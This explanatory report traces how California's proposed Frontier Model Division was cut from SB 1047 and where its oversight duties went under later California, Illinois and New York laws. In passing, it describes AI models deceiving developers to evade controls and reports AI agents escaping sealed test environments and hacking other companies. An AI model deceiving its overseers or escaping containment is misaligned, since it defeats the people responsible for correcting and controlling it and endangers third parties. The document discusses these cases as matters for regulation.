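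No official estimate of the Division's cost is readily available. The privacy committee recorded only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", which meant it had to go to the appropriations committees. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists two analyses by the Senate's appropriations committee, dated May 3 and May 16, which probably include a cost estimate. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), that committee voted 7 to 0 on May 6 to place the bill on its suspense file, which suggests it expected the cost to exceed the committee's threshold. The bill also included a public computing cluster, so the vote does not show how much of that cost came from the Division.

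The closest official figure for the Division's cost is an estimate for a different body, a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies that was proposed in a ballot measure. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on budgets, expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. The Division might have cost less, since it would mainly have read filings and written guidance, but very few companies would have shared the expense. If it had cost $20 million a year and five developers had paid equally, each would have owed $4 million a year, a small sum compared with the $100 million or more that each had spent on computing for a single model.

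The Assembly's appropriations committee put the bill on its suspense file on August 7. On August 15 the committee passed the bill 11 to 3, with amendments that removed the Division.

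## Why was the Frontier Model Division cut in August 2024, and did the cut help the bill?

Senator Wiener cut the Division to answer critics who thought SB 1047 created too much bureaucracy. The AI developer Anthropic, which had asked for the cut three weeks earlier, became more favourable to the bill afterwards. The trade associations and members of Congress who had opposed the bill still opposed it, and few of them had emphasised the Division in their objections. Both houses passed the amended bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, mainly because of which models it covered.

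### Anthropic's case against the Division

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic sent a letter, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood but promised its support if the legislature made every change on a long list. If the legislature made only some of the changes, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the amended bill.

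Anthropic agreed with much of the bill. It thought AI systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that companies lacked strong enough commercial reasons to prevent this. It wanted developers of models costing more than $100 million to write and publish safety plans, but it did not want the state to decide what the plans contained.

The case against the Division stemmed from the bill's testing requirement. The July version required testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The Attorney General could seek penalties from a developer that fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. Somebody therefore had to define what counted as good enough, which Anthropic thought was why the bill needed a new agency. But Anthropic also thought nobody knew enough yet to write such standards well. Its own leaders had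 spent months on the company's safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

Anthropic preferred to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe. If a weak safety plan contributed to a disaster, the developer would share the liability, which would give it a reason to write a good plan. The state could still act early against a developer that had no plan, did not follow its plan or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. Because California would not have to write detailed standards, it would not need the Division.

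Liability is a limited deterrent, though, because a company cannot pay out more than it has, and the damages from a disaster that kills thousands of people could be far larger. The threat of a lawsuit would then be weaker than the harm justifies, which is a reason to have someone check the plans beforehand.

Anthropic also objected to the Division itself, saying its mandate was "broad yet vague" and it had no experience of building frontier models. The company warned that, with so much latitude, the Division might follow its own opinions or political agenda and end up hurting startups and independent developers.

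These complaints were partly about existing offices. In the same passage, Anthropic objected to the bill's new powers for the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner, whose offices had no experience building frontier models. A new unit could have hired people with that experience. Anthropic also described agencies that would "define and enforce" standards, but the Division could not enforce anything and, by July, developers only had to consider its guidance. Still, a developer that ignored the guidance might have found it harder to show in court that its testing was adequate.

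In place of the Division, Anthropic suggested letting the Government Operations Agency, an existing office, adjust the compute threshold after public comment. But the agency could only have raised the threshold, so over time the law could have covered fewer models than the legislature had intended. This limit would have mattered more to developers than which office set the threshold.

### What the other critics objected to

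The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) mentioned the Division at least twice. In April, CalChamber (2024) complained that developers would have to certify the safety of their models to the Division under penalty of perjury, and argued that nobody could be as certain as the bill required. This objection to the certificate and the penalty would have applied equally if developers had sent the certificate to the Attorney General.

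On August 9, CalChamber objected to the Frontier Model Division itself, calling it "a totally new regulatory body" with an ambiguous and ambitious remit. This is the clearest objection to the Division from a trade association, but it came last in a list that began with criminal penalties, vague standards and liability for other people's misuse of a model. CalChamber may have been repeating an older complaint, because it placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which the Division had left in June.

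Three days later, the chamber's research foundation published an economic analysis, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). The consultants predicted that uncertainty about liability would cause much of California's AI industry to close or leave the state, but they did not mention the Division. They also repeated complaints from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the $100 million test left unclear which costs counted, and that the compute threshold was arbitrary and would catch startups as computing became more powerful. The complaint about the compute threshold supports giving an office the power to update it, as the bill did.

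Academics worried mostly about open models. In an article that CalChamber summarised, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might shut down. Researchers at several California universities also objected to what they saw as unscientific forecasts of AI risk.

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. According to CalChamber, she argued that the bill relied on safety guidance that did not exist yet and paid too little attention to present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Lofgren supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster but wanted the legislature to set the rest aside for further study.

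Some critics shared Anthropic's doubts about expertise. The technology news site Maginative (2024) reported that many thought the Division would not know enough to regulate such a fast-moving field. This objection is more serious than a general dislike of new agencies, since the Division would have reset the compute threshold and written safety guidance. But moving those jobs to another office does not supply the missing expertise.

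### Who removed it, and why

The fullest explanation is in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a nonprofit that lobbies for laws against catastrophic AI risks and co-sponsored the bill. Calvin wrote that Wiener had removed the Division because of feedback from people worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Wiener said in his announcement that the Attorney General had always been the bill's enforcer, so the state could still hold offenders to account without the Division.

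Both presented the cut as administrative tidying, and neither repeated Anthropic's argument that the state should stop setting standards before harm occurs. However, in a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said the amendments as a whole addressed "core concerns from industry leaders".

Anthropic probably had a large influence. Besides cutting the Division, Wiener took up its requests to:

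- make developers publish their safety plans
- limit penalties in cases where no harm had occurred
- drop the references to perjury
- delete a section on uniform prices for computing and AI models
- set a $10 million floor for fine-tuning

Others had asked for some of the same changes. CalChamber had complained about perjury, for instance, and Calvin wrote that startups had objected to the section on prices. Wiener also rejected several of Anthropic's requests. Developers still had 72 hours to report a safety incident, not the 15 days Anthropic wanted, and cloud companies still had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

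The Appropriations Committee's contribution is harder to establish. Wicks's committee had 315 bills on its suspense file when it met on August 15, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The official list of results, the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File* (2024), records the outcome for SB 1047 only as "Do pass as amended," and the committee gave no reason.

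The bill's official history does not show who wanted the changes. BillSponsor's copy labels several earlier rounds of changes "author's amendments", but not the August round. Yet Calvin called the August changes author amendments, and Wiener announced them as his own. Wiener may have negotiated the changes, which the committee then adopted. Or committee members may have been unwilling to release the bill without them. In that case the cut would have saved the bill in August, but there is no public evidence that anyone set this condition.

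Cost is a weak explanation for the cut. Even an inexpensive bill can reach a suspense file. In the Senate, the threshold was only $100,000 or $150,000 from the state's general fund, according to the chair of its appropriations committee in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). Fees from developers were meant to cover the Division's costs. The final bill dropped the fees but still required a state agency to write rules and guidance every year. Cutting the Division saved the cost of staff to review filings, but the state might have had to pay for the remaining work out of general funds.

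### Where the Division's duties went

Some published accounts of the final bill are wrong. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Adopted Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists the passed bill as creating a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* correctly reported the cut and called it the biggest change of the August amendments, but it assigned to the Board of Frontier Models some work that the bill gave to the Government Operations Agency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the reliable source because it is the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor.

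The table compares that text with the version of July 3.

| Duty | July 3 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the compute thresholds | Division, by regulation | Government Operations Agency, by regulation |
| Guidance on preventing severe harm | Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Instructions for auditors | Division, as guidance | Government Operations Agency, as binding regulation |
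| Receiving safety plans | Division | Attorney General gets a redacted copy, and the developer publishes it |
| Receiving yearly statements of compliance | Division | Attorney General |
| Receiving incident reports within 72 hours | Division | Attorney General |

The amended bill dropped some of the Division's duties. It no longer required anyone to review the yearly statements and publish a summary, or to publish incident reports with the developer's name removed. It also no longer provided for a committee to advise the governor on AI emergencies. The Attorney General would have received the reports but had no duty to do anything with them.

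The legislature cut the Division but made the rules for auditors stricter. The amended bill required the agency to issue binding regulations by January 1, 2027, and let the Attorney General seek civil penalties from an auditor who broke them intentionally or recklessly. The legislature also moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to January 2026. Auditors would therefore have worked for up to a year under general "best practices" before the agency had to publish its rules.

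The auditors could have given the agency's guidance more force than the bill's text did. If the agency recommends a test for whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a developer has to consider the guidance but may reject it and skip the test. Its auditor must assess whether the developer has met all its duties, including the duty to take reasonable care, and may conclude that skipping the test was a violation. The developer has to publish the audit report, with redactions. The Attorney General cannot seek a penalty without harm or an imminent threat, but could ask a court for an order. Calvin stressed that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so they would probably have been rare.

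The developers' safety plans also became more public. The July text required companies to send their full plans to the Division. The enrolled text instead required them to publish the plans, removing only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and to give the Attorney General the complete plan on request. Anthropic had proposed publication as a replacement for filing plans with the Division, although it looks like a tougher demand on developers. The company already published its own plan and thought the public was entitled to know how such plans worked.

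Publishing the plans would have let researchers, journalists and competitors compare them. Under the earlier version of the bill, only the Division could have done this for the whole industry. But outsiders could not have judged a test if its description was redacted, and the Attorney General would have had to ask for the full version. Incident reports would have been less public than before, because no office had to publish them, even in anonymous form.

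### The Board that stayed

Wiener kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. The governor would still have filled the open-source and industry seats, along with three new seats for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two more members. The expansion answered part of the complaint about expertise, but the experts would have sat on the Board, not in the agency that would draft the rules.

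Under the August amendments, the Board would no longer have supervised a division. Instead, an existing agency would have written new regulations and guidance, which could not have taken effect without the Board's approval. The amendments did not remove the dedicated regulator entirely, because the Board was still a new public body created to oversee the regulation of frontier AI.

The enrolled text also had conflict-of-interest rules, which the June section creating the Board had lacked. Members could not have a financial interest in any entity the Board regulated. The industry representative therefore could not have owned shares in a company that trained covered models, which would have excluded most current employees of the largest developers. Members were not to take instructions from anyone and could serve at most eight consecutive years. But whoever appointed them could dismiss them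 at any time, which weakened their independence.

### Did the cut win support?

Anthropic's view of the bill clearly improved, though the company did not quite endorse it. On August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. The letter listed the removal of the Division among the improvements, along with narrower enforcement before harm occurred.

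Anthropic had got the Division removed but was still worried about some of the same powers. Its first remaining concern was the Government Operations Agency, which had inherited the Division's work. Amodei pointed out that the agency could now set binding requirements for auditors, who would judge whether developers had taken reasonable care. He found the wording ambiguous, though he did not expect it to lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm. He also worried that the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

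The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill after the amendments. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) of August 23 told legislators that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. The Chamber acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with some concerns, such as perjury and the timing of training. It did not mention the Division, which it had complained about two weeks earlier, and it did not object to the larger Board. It still objected to vague definitions, liability for other people's misuse, checks on cloud customers and the use of computing power to define covered models.

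Other business groups also asked for a veto:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated August 22, warned that the bill would duplicate federal work and discourage the use of open models.
- A coalition that included NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom thanked the bill's supporters for their amendments in a letter of August 27, which the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces. But it argued that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.
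- Two technology trade associations wrote on August 30, after the bill had passed. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), they cited innovation, California's economy and national security.

The coalition opposed any law aimed at developers, so assigning the work to a different office could not have satisfied it. The U.S. Chamber's objection to duplicating federal work would also have applied to any state office.

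OpenAI did not endorse the bill after the amendments either, although Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency the year before. After the Assembly vote, it declined to comment and referred reporters to a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Wiener, according to a news report reposted by TechYes as *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

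On August 15, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and six other California Democrats in the House sent Newsom a letter, which Government Technology described as an unusual step into state politics. The committee amended the bill the same day. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that they still opposed the bill "even as amended". They welcomed the new duty to publish safety plans, but they thought that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped for such a law, that the bill would harm open models, and that Congress should take the lead.

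The two representatives were also concerned that if only a few large companies had to comply with the law, those companies might influence the regulatory process to protect their own position. Moving the work from the Division to another agency would not have removed this risk. The Board's ban on financial interests might have reduced it somewhat, but the ban did not apply to the agency's staff.

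The Senate votes are hard to interpret. The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May, and on August 29, after the Division had been cut, it accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. The cut probably didn't cause the increase in opposition, since many prominent opponents had spoken up over the summer and the bill had changed in many other ways. The bill also had little support left to gain in the Senate, where only one member had voted no in May.

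The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, seven more than the 41 it needed. The Los Angeles Times (2024) had reported that some people thought the August amendments weakened the bill but made passage more likely. The cut was decisive if at least eight members voted for the bill only because the Division was gone, but this can't be checked because the Assembly never held a floor vote on a version with the Division. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced slightly different totals on the day of each vote, 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate, perhaps because members changed their votes afterwards.

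Newsom vetoed the bill because of concerns about which models it covered, as Foley & Lardner (2024) noted, and his decision had little to do with the Division. His veto message objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. CalChamber had similarly complained in its floor alert that the bill treated size as a measure of risk.

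Neither the Division nor the agency that replaced it could have solved this problem, because neither could lower the $100 million floor. Lofgren welcomed the veto in a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) and repeated that AI risks were a matter for the federal government. Newsom, however, convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a framework for state regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

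## Which offices got the duties in the laws California and Illinois passed after the veto?

In both states, the duties went to offices that already existed. California's SB 53 divides them among the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, gives nearly all of them to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California laws that put the Government Operations Agency in charge of AI auditors. That agency would have housed the proposed Frontier Model Division.

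### What the governor's working group recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, quotes the report at length.

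The group argued that developers should explain the risks of their models, what they do about them, and how the two are related, because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group also wanted oversight of how companies test and use models internally, because a capable system might deceive the people checking it before anyone outside the company had access.

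The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The passages the committee quoted do not name an office to receive the reports. The legislature chose the office in amendments of September 5, 2025.

The group also thought no single threshold would work for every purpose. It wanted a way to update the thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measure behind them. Its example was the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider criteria besides computing power and has a scientific panel that can flag risky models below the threshold. California did not copy this part of the European system.

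### What each office does under SB 53

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. No official approves either document, and the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

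The Office of Emergency Services has the most duties. It runs the reporting system for critical safety incidents and must review every report from a developer, but it can choose which reports from the public to read. From January 2027 it sends the governor and the Legislature a yearly summary with no company names. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

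The office will probably receive fewer incident reports than the Division would have. SB 1047 would have required a report if someone stole a model's weights during training and this clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

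The Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. Before giving its advice, the department must consult academics, companies and open-source developers and consider other governments' standards.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The September amendments removed this power, and the committee listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns," without saying which opponents had asked for it. Still, the removal is good evidence that some opponents objected to rulemaking power itself, since the Attorney General's office was not a new agency.

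The Attorney General kept the power to sue. A large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The Attorney General can sue before any harm occurs, roughly as Anthropic had proposed in 2024. A company that writes an undemanding framework and follows it has not broken the law. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't.

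The table shows what happened to the main jobs that SB 1047 gave the Division in its July 2024 version.

| The Division's job | Who does it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Office of Emergency Services |
| Publish incident reports without names | Office of Emergency Services, as a yearly summary |
| Receive safety plans | No office, because developers publish them |
| Reset the compute threshold | No office (the Department of Technology only gives advice) |
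| Write guidance on preventing severe harm | No office |
| Review yearly certifications of compliance | No office, because developers file none |
| Write guidance for auditors | No office, because SB 53 requires no audits |

An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but the September amendments that removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power also removed the audit requirement. The only significant rulemaking power left belongs to the Office of Emergency Services, which may designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's. It cannot use this power to write stricter requirements.

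In one respect, SB 53 requires more of the state than the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed. The vetoed bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who would not have had to act on them. SB 53 requires a state office to read the reports and tell the Legislature what they contain.

### Who supported and opposed SB 53

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, many AI safety organizations and the University of California supported it. Anthropic is the only large AI developer on the committee's list of supporters. OpenAI, Google and Meta are listed as neither supporters nor opponents. They may have been neutral or left the matter to trade associations.

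Anthropic wrote that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and would legally require what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. It feared that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety programmes and publish less in order to compete. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for Congress.

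The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Association opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took a softer position, opposing it unless the legislature amended it. Their joint letter raised several objections:

- The revenue test would exempt small companies with dangerous models. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the working group's own warning against thresholds based on company size.
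- The bill should make clear that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.
- California's whistleblower laws already covered AI, so a special rule for one industry would cause confusion.
- Penalties were too high for paperwork errors, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

The first objection is partly right, because the revenue test exempts smaller companies from publishing a framework. But a smaller company whose model passes the compute threshold still has to publish basic information and report incidents.

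The associations' only complaint about an office was that the Office of Emergency Services would receive quarterly summaries of internal risks, which they called unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain. They wanted strong safeguards for the information, but did not argue that a different office should receive it or that this one lacked the expertise to understand it. A year earlier, CalChamber had attacked the Division as a new body, but the published part of this letter contains no comparable complaint. The letter may not reflect every group's final position, since the committee noted that some might not have had time to react to the September amendments.

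The Senate's first vote on SB 53, which was 37 to 0, is weak evidence that senators approved of giving the work to existing offices, because they voted before the legislature had settled who would do what. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a later analysis for the Senate, attributes the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and its publication duties to the Assembly's September amendments. The same amendments gave the Department of Technology its advisory job.

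The privacy committee had earlier passed SB 53 by 10 to 0, when the bill still required audits and gave the Attorney General rulemaking power. Legislators were apparently willing to accept both, at least in committee, before the sponsors narrowed the bill to answer its critics.

### Illinois: one emergency agency with more powers

Illinois began with a bill much like California's, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026. Under that bill, the emergency management agency would have received incident reports, and the Department of Innovation and Technology would have recommended updates to the definitions. The law that passed, SB 315, has the same name but gives more of the work to one office.

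Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives that work to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency. Developers send incident reports to both the agency and the Attorney General, and both must review them. The agency also receives the summaries of internal risks. Starting in 2029, it writes a yearly report on incidents and developments in frontier AI safety, including any changes it recommends to the act. As in California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold.

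The agency has some powers that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. From the start of 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee if it wants to build, release or run a frontier model in Illinois. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

By the definition used here, this is registration rather than licensing, because the agency does not decide whether a model is safe or whether a company deserves permission. A developer meets the requirement by filing accurate information and paying. Unlike the Frontier Model Division, which could not have fined anyone, the agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing or for filing false information, after a hearing and without going to court.

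Illinois also adopted a funding method similar to the fees planned for the Division in SB 1047. Each large developer pays a share of the agency's cost of administering the act, including any shortfall from earlier years. The act does not specify how to calculate the shares. SB 53's main provisions include no comparable charge.

Illinois's law differs most from California's in requiring large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. No state office really oversees the auditors. The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and the main conditions are that the auditor has relevant expertise, neither side has a financial interest in the other, and payment does not depend on the result.

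The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. The audit does not have to establish that a model is safe. The company publishes the report with permitted redactions and sends the same version to the agency and the Attorney General. The act does not entitle either office to an unredacted copy, even on request.

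The Illinois act requires audits but gives no one the job of setting detailed standards for them. The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, but the act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. SB 1047 as passed would have imposed binding state rules on auditors and penalized those who broke them.

Despite that gap, both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis of SB 813. OpenAI had not endorsed SB 1047, even after its amendments, so supporting a law that requires registration and audits was a considerable change. It probably helped that Illinois's audits check a company's compliance with a framework the company writes itself.

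Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, an AI safety group and the emergency agency by clarifying who could do the audits, what they should cover and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Representative Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said they were comfortable keeping the audit requirement because specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

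The bill had sponsors from both parties, and the Senate vote was 52 to 5, according to the news account *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. The amendments suggest that the content of the audits caused more difficulty than the choice of agency.

### California's two laws on auditors

SB 813 came much closer to creating a new body. In July 2026 the bill still provided for a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, including the Attorney General or a deputy. The commission would have belonged to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which opened that month under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

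The commission would have written two sets of standards for AI auditors, one for checking whether a system met the minimum requirements of state law and one for checking whether it went substantially beyond them. It would also have set criteria for a select group of auditors called independent verification organizations. Under the bill, the commission would have been dissolved if another bill created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, which would have taken over its work.

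The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, defended the new body, arguing that technical rules written into a statute can become obsolete before they take effect, while a standing commission could revise them. Encode worried about who would control the commission and wanted the Legislature to appoint some of its members. McNerney agreed to give the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each.

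CalChamber objected directly to the commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards organizations can call on thousands of experts. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advisory or closer to regulation, or whether the commission would have to follow the usual public comment procedures. This objection was more specific than its 2024 complaint about the Division, and stronger, because the commission's remit covered all of AI and not just a few frontier developers.

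TechNet objected instead that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own frameworks, so companies might have to satisfy conflicting ideas of best practice. That problem would exist whichever California office wrote the standards.

The committee suggested integrating the commission more fully into its parent agency, or having working groups draft the standards. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee sent SB 813 back to the Rules Committee, and McNerney then removed the commission from the bill.

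The signed text of SB 813 resembles the committee's suggestions. It assigns the work to the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. CalChamber's point about expertise may well have been decisive, though the text alone is not proof. The final bill also dropped both tiers of state-written standards, which addressed much of TechNet's complaint.

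The statute gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to set application requirements and criteria for verification organizations, and procedures for suspending or removing them. Newsom has since ordered it to publish the criteria by May 2027. Designated organizations must report each year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system passed an audit, but the audit does not settle the case.

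The Assembly passed this version 67 to 6. The Senate then accepted it 39 to 0 according to LegiScan, or 37 to 0 according to the bill's action history. This version did not require audits or create a new commission, so opponents had much less to object to than in June.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, created a new state registry of AI auditors, which becomes compulsory in 2029. The trade news site CIO Dive reports that the law sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The Government Operations Agency runs the registry, so the state did not need a new board.

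The registry also addressed an industry complaint. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, CalChamber, TechNet and two other associations had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession, and that auditors needed recognised credentials, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. The privacy committee concluded that California had failed to require audits mainly because it lacked this framework, and less because of hostility to audits themselves. A registry was an obvious first step, and its costs fall on auditors instead of AI developers.

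Illinois requires frontier developers to hire auditors but does not approve the auditors. California will vet auditors, but neither SB 53 nor SB 813 requires frontier developers to hire them. A developer that needs an Illinois audit in 2028 could choose an organization that California has designated, if there are any by then.

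## How did New York come to create a new oversight office?

Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, added the office to the RAISE Act in December 2025, in their last round of negotiations. The bill the legislature passed in June gave all the work to existing offices. The sponsors presented the office as something they had won that California's law lacks, but published accounts do not make clear who first proposed it. The same deal gave AI companies lighter duties and much smaller penalties.

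### From two existing offices to a new one

Under Bores's first version, large developers would have hired outside auditors to check compliance, with yearly reports going to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the audits before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also removed whistleblower protections, which Bores's office thought state labour law mostly covered already.

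The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), as passed on June 12, 2025, gave oversight to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions and send both offices a copy. On request, it had to show them the plan with only the redactions that federal law required. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

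The Attorney General could sue for penalties or a court order. But the bill didn't require either office to review what it received, or give either one the power to write rules or charge developers for the work.

Berman and Oberfield (2025) note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the bill reached Hochul only in December. She reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's SB 53 or to veto the bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) similarly reports that she first proposed California's exact wording, and that legislators then bargained for measures that went further.

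Hochul signed the June text unchanged on December 19. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), legislative leaders had agreed with her on changes that included an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The chapter amendment with those changes passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on March 19, so it seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

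The terms announced in December match the final March text on the main points. The table compares the June bill with that text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
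| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Not covered as such |
| Less redacted safety plan | Two offices can see it on request | No office has a stated right to see it |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Incident reports, within 72 hours | Attorney General and homeland security division | New office in DFS |
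| Binding rules | No power to make them | New office can make them |
| Cost of oversight | Not addressed | Large developers pay |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The reporting deadline stayed at 72 hours, but the list of reportable incidents shrank. The June text required a developer to report stolen model weights, the failure of a technical control, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text, as in California, a developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

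This difference matters for the kind of incident that worried people in 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The June list would have covered such an escape fairly easily. Under the final text, a developer has to report an escape that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The new office may therefore hear about fewer incidents than the two existing offices would have.

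### What the office can do

The act provides for an office inside DFS that reports to the department's superintendent and carries out the law, but does not name the office. Hochul's administration calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

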